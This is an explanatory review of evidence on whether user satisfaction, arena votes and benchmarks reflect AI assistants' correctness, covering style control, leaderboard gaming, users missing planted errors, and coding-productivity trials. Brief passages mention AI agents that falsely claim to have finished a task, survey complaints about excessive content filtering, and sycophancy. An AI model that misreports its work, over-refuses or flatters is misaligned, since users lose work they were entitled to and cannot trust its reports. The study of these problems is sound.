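*UXBench Pro* also casts doubt on the ranking. It tested several reward models on 800 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same request, with logs showing which reply the user had preferred. A reward model of the same type as the one in *UXBench*, trained on likes and dislikes, picked the preferred reply in 52.75% of pairs, barely better than chance. One trained to compare two replies directly picked it in 76.9%, and human annotators averaged 82.7%. A model that relies heavily on the conversation would do badly on this test, because the conversation is the same for both replies.

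Even a weak preference can produce a stable ranking when averaged over 4,900 replies, but it may be a preference for some feature of style that the users in the second test did not care about. *UXBench Pro* switched to the direct comparison, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of seven assistants. Of the four models in both studies, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 and GPT-5.5 kept their order, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from first to last. The second study also used different requests and switched off the models' extended reasoning, which the first had set to its maximum, so the new scoring method may not explain the whole change. The gaps were also small. Assuming the usual scale for Bradley–Terry scores, the strongest assistant, Qwen3.7-Max, would beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in only about 57% of comparisons.

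The researchers' own human evaluation was more favourable. Five experts compared 30 pairs of replies in each of three settings. When the reward model had rated one reply good and the other bad, the experts preferred the one rated good 83.3% of the time. They preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.3% of the time, and to Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro 63.0% of the time. With only 30 pairs, 63.0% is compatible with no preference. The experts were also judging on behalf of users, whose actual choices they could not see.

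Using a general language model as the judge would not solve the problem, because the result depends on which model is used. With GPT-5.2 as judge, GPT-5.2 came first at 78.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.5%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, Gemini scored 95.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, mostly rated its competitors' replies above its own when it compared pairs of replies.

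Two features of the data could also affect the ranking. All the conversations come from a Chinese product, and the researchers report that Chinese models had an advantage on requests that called for local knowledge. The requests were also chosen because users had disliked the original model's answers, which may put the models most similar to it at a disadvantage.

To test whether the results generalise, the researchers had nine of the models answer requests from Arena-Hard, WildBench and AlpacaEval, three English-language benchmarks. The rankings were broadly similar to the one in *UXBench*, with rank correlations of about 0.73, 0.60 and 0.49 respectively. GPT-5.5 moved most, from second on AlpacaEval to a tie for seventh on Yuanbao's requests. But the same reward model scored all four sets of replies, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's biases. These benchmarks also consist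 largely of open-ended requests, so the agreement does not show that models with more correct answers please users more.

### What people say in a survey

The late-2025 survey by Awan and colleagues asked people directly about whole products rather than single replies. The respondents came from 37 countries, mainly in North America and South Asia. About 28% were software developers, and 82% used at least two of the seven products. The table below compares their ratings with the *UXBench* scores of models from around the same time.

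| Product | Survey satisfaction (1 to 5) | Model in *UXBench* | New replies predicted to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3.80 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | GPT-5 | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek | 3.78 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.2% |
| Gemini | 3.51 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% |

Gemini has the highest score in the last column and the lowest satisfaction. This is weak evidence that satisfaction falls as benchmark scores rise, because the survey's differences between these four products were not statistically significant and respondents did not say which model they had used. The result still suggests that the benchmark should not be used to predict which product people will be happiest with.

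People choose chat assistants for more than their replies. ChatGPT's users rated its interface as a more important reason for using it (4.06 out of 5) than the quality of its answers (3.55). Claude's users rated answer quality (3.80) above the interface (3.47). DeepSeek's users gave their highest rating to recommendations from other people (4.02). An overall rating hides differences between tasks. Claude averaged 4.00 for technical work and 3.14 for creating content, whereas Gemini averaged 3.19 and 3.48.

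Some of the large apparent difference between the complaints in the survey and the reasons for dislikes comes from how the researchers drew the categories. In *UXBench*, factual errors and unreliable information (which includes claims users cannot verify) together account for 21.1% of dislikes, close to the survey's 22.4% for fabricated content.

The difference in verbosity is harder to explain. *UXBench* counts repetition together with verbosity, and the two account for 34.3% of dislikes. In the survey, verbosity's share is 7.6%, and adding complaints about repetition raises it only to 13.5%. A long reply may cause only momentary irritation, which a button records better than a survey does, or Yuanbao may have been wordier than the products in the survey.

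Excessive content filtering made up 15.3% of the frustrations in the survey, but refusals and safety problems made up only 0.9% of the dislikes. The Tencent researchers had removed conversations with sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content before building the benchmark, which probably removed many refusals too. Other frustrations, such as message limits (8.8%), don't involve a reply that the user could dislike. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, came up in only 5 of the 170 survey answers, perhaps because people seldom notice it when it works.

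## Public voting leaderboards: separating substance from presentation

People who answered the survey of chat products knew which product they were rating, so ChatGPT's interface or a friend's recommendation of DeepSeek could affect their ratings. Public voting sites avoid this by hiding the names until people have voted. The largest, now called Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena. By 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

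Visitors to Arena compare two anonymous answers to their own request, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the models' names are visible don't count. This removes the influence of brand and interface, but the vote is the same whether a visitor preferred an answer because it was correct, longer, or had tidy headings.

### From votes to scores

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, since a weak model can win often if it meets weaker ones. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength, β. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

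P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually scale these strengths so that a 400-point lead corresponds to ten expected wins for each loss. On that scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time.

The rating formula has no term for correctness. It can place two models on the same scale without a direct comparison by using their results against common opponents. This assumes that preferences are consistent, so that if model A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. That is a strong assumption if B wins votes for accuracy and C wins them for friendliness.

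### Adding length and formatting to the formula

In August 2024 the leaderboard's operators wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their method, known as style control, which adds terms for presentation to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

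Each z is a difference between the two answers in length, headers, lists or bold text, and each γ is the amount by which voters reward that feature. For length, the operators calculate (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B) and then normalise the result. Before normalisation, a 20-token difference gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens (word fragments), but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. The strengths now describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

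Suppose that two invented models meet 200 times, and that B usually writes more.

| Longer answer | Battles | Won by A |
|---|---|---|
| B's | 160 | 64 (40%) |
| A's | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| All battles | 200 | 94 (47%) |

Without style control, B wins 53% of the battles and leads by about 21 points. To control for length, let z be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is, and let d be β_A − β_B. The logarithm of A's odds in each group of battles gives one equation:

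d + γ = ln(30/10) = 1.10

d − γ = ln(64/96) = −0.41

The solution is d = 0.35 and γ = 0.75. A now leads by 60 points and is expected to win 59% of battles between answers of equal length. The estimate depends heavily on the 40 battles in which A's answer was longer. If B's answers had always been longer, these votes would not have been enough to separate B's strength from the effect of its answers' length, and γ would have had to be estimated from battles between other models.

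In the real data, length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the coefficients for lists, headers and bold text ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If LMSYS normalised by the standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation is worth about 43 points. Lists had a coefficient of 0.111 when the regression left out length, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

With all four features controlled, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

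### What the adjustment leaves in and takes out

Longer answers may contain more useful content. In the invented example, suppose the requests were for recipes, and B's longer answers gave the oven temperature while A's left it out. The votes and the regression would be the same, but A's 60-point lead would come from counting the oven temperature as presentation. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. It proposed randomised trials, which could vary length while keeping the content the same.

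The adjusted score is also no measure of correctness. A false answer of ordinary length and formatting keeps every vote it wins.

The score also still reflects any feature of style that the regression omits. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the answer's tone, as classified by Gemini 2.0 Flash. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral tone −0.026, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though this figure doesn't adjust for which models wrote them. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them.

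Using a single γ also means assuming that voters reward a feature equally whatever they asked for. In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators noticed that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, so they went back to the plain formula as the default on the leaderboard for such answers while they studied the difference.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that a version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. That version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one people could download.

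LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta had labelled the model experimental and described it as optimised for conversation. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

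LMArena then tested the version Meta had released, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. AiNews reports that this version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The experimental version dropped in the ranking when Chen and colleagues controlled for length, formatting, emojis and tone, so presentation seems to explain part of its success. The emojis attracted the most attention, but their coefficient suggests that they won few votes by themselves. The episode shows that a developer can tune a model to win many more votes, but not whether the tuning reduced its accuracy, because none of these statements includes a comparison of how often the two versions were right.

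### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that LMArena published scores only for models that developers released, so a company could test many versions without disclosing how the unreleased ones scored. Meta tested 27 unnamed versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before the Llama 4 release. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

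They tried the practice themselves. When they entered the same model twice, as if it were two different models, the entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points higher than a single entry.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered that the scores of 1052 and 1069 were within the margin of error, about 20 points either way for each. It also rejected Singh and colleagues' earlier estimate of a gain of about 100 points, because their simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and the gain faded as new votes came in. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the simulated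 submissions were identical.

The two estimates differ largely because of that last detail. The best of 20 scores drawn from a bell curve averages 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 among the versions' scores. The best of 50 averages 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5, roughly what luck alone would produce with 3,000 votes. LMArena's figure is reasonable for copies of one model, but the versions developers test differ from one another.

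LMArena argues that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model, and that a good leaderboard should help developers find their best one. A real difference between versions would still appear in new votes, but it would show only that one version is better at winning votes. A developer who uses votes to pick one version out of 27 selects for length and cheerfulness as well as accuracy. Willison objected separately that the operators' first reply didn't address the hiding of unflattering scores.

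Developers of popular models received more of the Arena conversations. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of all the data. To test the effect of this data, they trained models on mixtures containing from 0 to 70% of it. Across that range, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result may not carry over to human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a language model as its judge.

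### The leaderboard in late 2026

Developers may still test as many private versions as Arena has capacity for, and they still receive the scores in private. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, Arena does not follow the main recommendation of Singh and colleagues, to publish every score permanently. If a model was tested anonymously, however, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. LMArena first planned to do this only if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, but the current policy has no such threshold. A developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

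The policy also covers cases like Maverick's. If a developer wants a score listed before release, it must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the public version will be identical to the one tested. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it retests it.

Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from chats that start with one model and that it turns into battles partway through. Those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its formula for each bias, much as it had for length. Next to each rank, it now shows the range of ranks that the margins of error allow.

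For agents, Arena no longer relies on votes alone. A leaderboard it launched in June 2026 uses signs such as file downloads, disapproval and retries, which are open to the same doubts as the signs in Yuanbao's logs. One sign, steerability, originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. This gave agents that made more mistakes more chances to earn credit, and no credit to an agent that got things right the first time. Arena changed the definition in September. In October it added an index that tracks, among other failures, agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena also launched a ranking by reward models trained on past votes in July, according to its *Product Changelog*.

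### DSArena: longer runs and more charts

The answers people vote on can be much longer than a chat reply. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected blind votes on complete data analyses. Users uploaded their own data with a question and chose one model. The site added a second model, and both wrote a report. The reports averaged 13 pages and took 12 minutes to produce. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, with GPT-5.6 Sol second and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash third.

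Users could give reasons for their votes, and did so in 1,751 cases. The most common reasons were that the winner was more complete (60.9%), was more accurate (48.5%), or had better charts (31.8%). Only 11.1% of these votes mentioned speed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest among votes that cited accuracy, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest among those that cited completeness or charts.

Sun and colleagues then added nine features to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each odds ratio below is the factor by which a report's odds of winning are multiplied when it exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on that feature, measured on a logarithmic scale. An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship. The ratios in the last column control for the models and the other eight features.

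| Feature | Reports with more of it won | Odds ratio, controlling for model | Odds ratio, controlling for model and other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.51 | 1.68 |
| Running time | 69.3% | 1.83 | 1.59 |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| Generated files | 67.2% | 1.48 | 1.24 |
| Tool calls | 64.1% | 1.48 | 1.08 |
| Words | 68.3% | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| Pages | 50.4% | 1.31 | 0.73 |

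An odds ratio of 1.68 would turn an even match into a 63% chance of winning. The last three rows are statistically compatible with no effect. Reports with more words won 68.3% of the time, but extra words brought no detectable advantage after controlling for the number of tables, figures and so on. This illustrates the problem with style control, because an apparent preference for length may be a preference for what longer reports contain. Likewise, an apparent preference for charts may be a preference for more thorough analysis, since a report with more charts may have examined more of the data.

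The result for running time probably reflects the extra work an agent did in that time, since users had little reason to prefer a longer wait. Some users lost patience and stopped an unfinished run after the other report was ready, and 80.6% of these stops came within ten minutes. If such runs never led to a vote, the votes understate how much people mind delay.

### When the better charts and the sounder analysis are in different reports

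Three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro) judged 500 of the same pairs, and each agreed with the human vote about two thirds of the time. When two reports had different numbers of figures, people chose the one with more figures 69.7% of the time and the judges did so 56.7% of the time on average, a gap of 13.0 percentage points. The gap for page count was 11.3 points. The judges were more likely than people to choose the report with more tool calls or generated files.

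In the full set of votes, the report with more pages won 50.4% of the time, but in these 500 pairs people chose it 68.9% of the time. A random sample of this size should not differ by so much, and Sun and colleagues do not explain the difference. So the gaps between people and judges may be different for DSArena as a whole.

In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 15 of them (40.5%), while the judges chose it in 68% to 78%. In one pair, the user preferred Claude Opus 4.6's analysis of survival data, which had the stronger charts, but all three judges preferred GPT-5.6 Terra's. Two of them credited it with allowing for subjects whose outcome was still unknown and with recognising that the lack of a significant difference between two groups does not prove them equal. A user who relied on the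 other report could have drawn a false conclusion.

With only 37 pairs, 40.5% is compatible with people choosing at random between the two reports. The comparison with the judges also means little, because the judges decided which report was more correct and would tend to vote for it. To establish that charts outweigh correctness, researchers would need pairs in which one report has a known error. Still, if correctness had strongly guided these votes, people should have chosen the more correct report well over half the time.

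### Differences between voters and between questions

Arena and DSArena take votes from whoever visits their sites. For the HUMAINE study, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) instead recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, with quotas for age, ethnicity and politics. Participants each chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of four qualities and overall. The researchers extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties and to let each model's strength vary with the rater's group, then weighted the results to match the census.

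Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall among 28 models, but the rankings depended on who was voting. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it was fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

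Many of the lower-ranked models had almost equal scores, so small differences in votes could move them several places. These near-ties can't easily explain why age mattered more than politics or ethnicity. Another possible explanation is that people of different ages asked about different topics. If older participants asked more about health and younger ones more about technology, a model could suit one group better even if everyone had the same taste in answers.

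Rankings also varied with the quality voters were asked to judge. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Magistral Medium ranked second for conversational flow, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust and safety. Developers might reasonably use the same votes to choose one model for a tax helpline and another for a companion app.

Participants found some qualities much harder to compare than others. They declared a tie on trust and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. On communication style, they declared a tie in 17% to 20% of comparisons, depending on age. On task performance, the tie rate was 32% in the youngest group and 39% in the oldest. In at least 22% of their comparisons, then, the youngest participants declared a tie on task performance but still chose an overall winner. Style may have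 decided many of these choices, though participants could also have been considering how smoothly the conversation went.

Such ties don't mean the two answers were equally correct, since participants had no answer key and may have missed errors. Petrova and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the favourite in their study, ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of standard benchmarks. The two rankings cover different sets of models and tasks, so the drop from first to 13th only roughly indicates how far preference and correctness diverge.

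## Whether users notice wrong answers and lost time

Participants in the HUMAINE study may have overlooked errors, but nobody counted the errors in the answers they received. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the errors themselves. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues did this in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), which studied conversational search, where an assistant answers a question with a short text instead of a list of web pages.

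### Ten questions with planted errors

They chose ten questions, such as how often to run to lose weight and why Airbus stopped making the A380. GPT-3.5 summarised web passages on each, and the researchers edited the summaries into four versions. Two were correct, one with a link to a source and one without. The other two contained errors, one with a link that was broken or didn't support the answer and one with no link. One question was where to combine mountain hikes with wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer was Mendoza in Argentina, and the false one was the Penedès in Catalonia, where nobody makes Malbec.

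In autumn 2023, 96 crowd workers in the United States each read one version of the answer to every question, so they never saw both a true and a false version. They could open the links before rating each answer's correctness, their confidence in its accuracy and their satisfaction, all from 1 to 4.

| Rating | Correlation with satisfaction | p-value, planted errors | p-value, errors varying by question |
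|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.634 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Confidence in accuracy | 0.660 | 0.244 | below 0.001 |
| Satisfaction | – | 0.306 | below 0.001 |

Łajewska and colleagues report that the planted errors had no significant effect on any rating. Their table seems to contradict this, because it includes a p-value of 0.014, below their threshold of 0.05. With 960 ratings, however, that p-value corresponds to an effect that, if real, explains only about half a percent of the variance in perceived correctness. Removing the link or supplying a bad one made no detectable difference.

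The workers were more satisfied with answers they believed were correct. Of 133 comments that praised an answer's correctness, 126 came with a satisfaction rating of 3 or 4. But whether workers believed an answer was correct hardly depended on whether it was.

### What a null result from ten questions can show

The experiment is good evidence that these workers did not, on average, mark down these false answers by much, but it does not show that errors never affect ratings. The effect of an error differed significantly from question to question (last column of the table). Errors may have lowered satisfaction on some questions and raised it on others, perhaps because the false version read better, and the average would hide both effects.

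Ten questions is also a small sample to generalise from. Suppose that errors lower satisfaction by different amounts on different questions, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The average over ten questions then has a standard error of at least 0.4/√10, or 0.13 points, so the experiment could easily miss a typical drop of 0.2. Recruiting more workers doesn't solve this, because they rate the same ten questions. After 36 workers had taken part, the researchers calculated that the study had little power to detect an effect and recruited 60 more. The researchers suggest using more questions in future studies.

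The workers also had little reason to check the answers, since they received $3 for the whole task and were unfamiliar with most of the topics. Someone about to book a flight based on an answer would probably check it. But the researchers deliberately made the errors isolated and easy to detect, and they expect errors in real conversations to be harder to spot. Workers who said they knew a topic well did not react detectably more to its errors than other workers did, though self-rated familiarity is a rough measure of knowledge.

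A companion study makes it less likely that the workers were careless. In that study, 27 people read answers to ten contested questions, such as how Watergate affected Richard Nixon's legacy. Some answers covered several viewpoints equally, and others covered only one or gave one most of the space. These differences did affect ratings of diversity, balance and satisfaction, with small to medium effects, even though the study had fewer workers than the first and no more questions. A reader can often tell from the text alone that an answer is one-sided, but not that a fluent paragraph about the Penedès names the wrong grape for its vineyards.

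### How missed errors distort ratings

If users miss most errors, their ratings give an assistant little credit for making fewer. Suppose that noticing an error lowers a user's rating by 3 points and that an error they miss has no effect. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *d* the share of errors that users notice, and *s* the average rating when they notice nothing wrong. Then

Average rating = s − 3 × (1 − a) × d

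If one assistant is right 90% of the time, another is right 80% of the time, and each error a user notices lowers the rating by 3 points, the better assistant's average rating is 0.24 points higher when users notice 80% of errors. It is only 0.03 points higher when they notice 10%. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a study needs about 270 ratings per assistant to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the larger difference, and about 17,000 to detect the smaller one.

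The less accurate assistant can even get the higher rating if its errors are harder to notice. Suppose the more accurate assistant shows its working, so users catch half its errors, while the other writes so smoothly that they catch only a tenth. The first assistant's rating falls by 0.15 points and the second's by 0.06. This simple model leaves out correct answers that users wrongly reject and errors they discover only after giving a rating.

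### Programmers and plausible answers

An early and often quoted study of missed errors is *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024). They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, to the ChatGPT of 2023 and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. That error rate cannot be used to judge current models. Twelve programmers then compared some of the answers with human ones. They usually preferred the human answers, but they chose ChatGPT's 35% of the time, citing its thoroughness and articulate style. They overlooked its misinformation 39% of the time.

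In the study by Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues, programmers who used GitHub Copilot to assess a medical records program seem to have caught much less. Copilot gave a verdict on each of 148 requirements derived from HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data, along with its reasoning and the location of the supporting code. Two experts had made the same assessments independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

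The programmers agreed with 91% to 94% of Copilot's assessments, depending on which of the three parts they were rating. Yet its verdicts matched the experts' poorly, and its code locations were even worse, with an F1 score of 0.20. The programmers still agreed most strongly with the locations, rating them 3.34 out of 4 on average. In one case, the requirement was to have procedures for creating passwords, and Copilot cited a file named ResetPasswordAction.java. The participant strongly agreed. Spotting the mistake from the file's name requires considering whether resetting a password is the same as creating one.

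With agreement this high, the programmers could have caught few errors. If half the verdicts were wrong and the programmers rejected only wrong ones, they would still have accepted at least 82% of the wrong verdicts.

However, the accuracy figures may make Copilot look worse than it was. Verdicts had four levels, so calling a requirement "weakly satisfied" when the experts said "satisfied" counted as an error. A file other than the one the experts chose might have supported a verdict equally well. The reported F1 of 0.203 for locations is incompatible with the reported precision of 0.151 and recall of 0.142 if all three describe the same data, because F1 combines precision and recall and cannot exceed the larger of the two. Using 0.15 instead would not change the conclusion. The researchers hired 49 programmers, but only 34 conversations remained after they filtered out low-quality responses.

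### What users do to a model's accuracy

Users can also get a wrong answer from a model that would answer the same question correctly if tested alone. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from the benchmark MMLU. It tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B 50 times on each question, then had people answer the same questions with help from one of the models. The main study had 650 participants, who earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Half used the chatbot from the start, and half first tried each question on their own.

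By itself, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the gap in their accuracy was 9 points for those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points for those who had tried the question first. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy by itself and users' accuracy was only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if using the model were equivalent to testing it. The model's benchmark score differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 points when it could reply only with the letter of an option, as is common on leaderboards, and by 10 points when it could answer freely.

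The stronger model still produced better results, so its benchmark score had some value. With only two models, the study cannot show how well benchmarks would rank a larger set. But it suggests why satisfaction might diverge from benchmark scores even if users are good judges. If two assistants help someone almost equally, that person may reasonably rate them almost equally, even when one scores much higher on a benchmark. Chang and colleagues do not report satisfaction ratings that could test this.

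To see how users went wrong, the researchers examined conversations in which a user got a question wrong with help from a model that had answered it correctly all 50 times alone. There were over 300 such conversations with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama.

| What the chatbot told the user | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

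In most cases, then, the chatbot had never given a correct answer for the user to reject. Users often asked a related but different question or left out information that a mathematics problem needed. Only 34% of all conversations followed the benchmark's pattern, in which the user copies the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the user submits that answer.

Users also corrected mistakes. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but that users answered correctly with its help. In about half of these conversations, the model had given the right answer, probably because of how the user asked. In the rest, users chose correctly without being told the answer, although some may have guessed, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Participants who first tried a question alone corrected 54% of their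 wrong answers with the chatbot's help, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Simulated users tend not to reproduce this mixture of damage and repair. Without special training, GPT-4o as a simulated user greatly overestimated how many questions people would get right, because it didn't make the mistakes they made. Training it on some of the human conversations raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy across questions from about 0.4 to 0.63–0.65.

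### Feeling faster

Users find it harder to judge whether an assistant saved time than to notice that a reply is long or slow, because they have to estimate how long the job would have taken without the assistant.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools from February to June 2025. According to the trial's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

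Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. Afterwards, according to the passage Willison quotes, the developers estimated that AI had shortened the tasks by 20%. By these averages, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken 100 minutes without it, but the developer would have guessed that it would take about 149 minutes without AI.

The slowdown was measured with earlier tools and is now a historical result. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the second trial's design.

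| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates are compatible with no change, but they probably understate how much time AI saves. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long the original task had taken. METR (2026) thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before,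 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

Developers may have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up, even if they misjudge by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

Developers' own estimates are still far higher. Respondents to a survey published in May 2026 reported a median threefold increase in speed (METR, 2026). Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, and METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind. The survey and the trials covered different people and tasks, so the threefold figure could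 be much too high or include gains that the trials missed.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured time on a task that participants did not choose. They had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot, and because it compared two models, it does not measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It does show that the choice of model can make a large difference to efficiency in late 2026, which the 2025 figure would not suggest.

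A developer may also judge their own time correctly while a colleague loses time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of coding, meetings and project work at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. AI agents made coding more productive, but reviewing the code took longer, and a larger share of updates needed revision. A developer's rating of the assistant may leave out the reviewer's extra work.

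### When checking is easy enough

Satisfaction can follow accuracy when users have the evidence in front of them and know enough to interpret it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave people such evidence in a study of ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn is the right answer for the 1947 film, and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake. An annotator who knows that the user meant the remake and has the relevant facts at hand can easily see that "Edmund Gwenn" is wrong.

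Annotators from a university read pairs of conversations in which GPT-5.4-mini had answered the same question under two methods. They saw what the user had meant, along with supporting context, and chose the better final answer or called it a tie. They expressed a preference in 57 of 96 comparisons, and in 41 of those (72%) they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 82%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

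This is evidence against the claim that people's preferences ignore correctness, but it is limited. The correctness score came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with a reference answer and also gave credit for extra depth. Some of the agreement may therefore arise because people preferred fuller answers and the model scored them higher. The 72% agreement rate also excludes 39 ties. Counting each tie as half an agreement lowers the rate to 63%, though some of those pairs may have been equally good. And most people who ask an assistant a question don't have the supporting context beside the reply.

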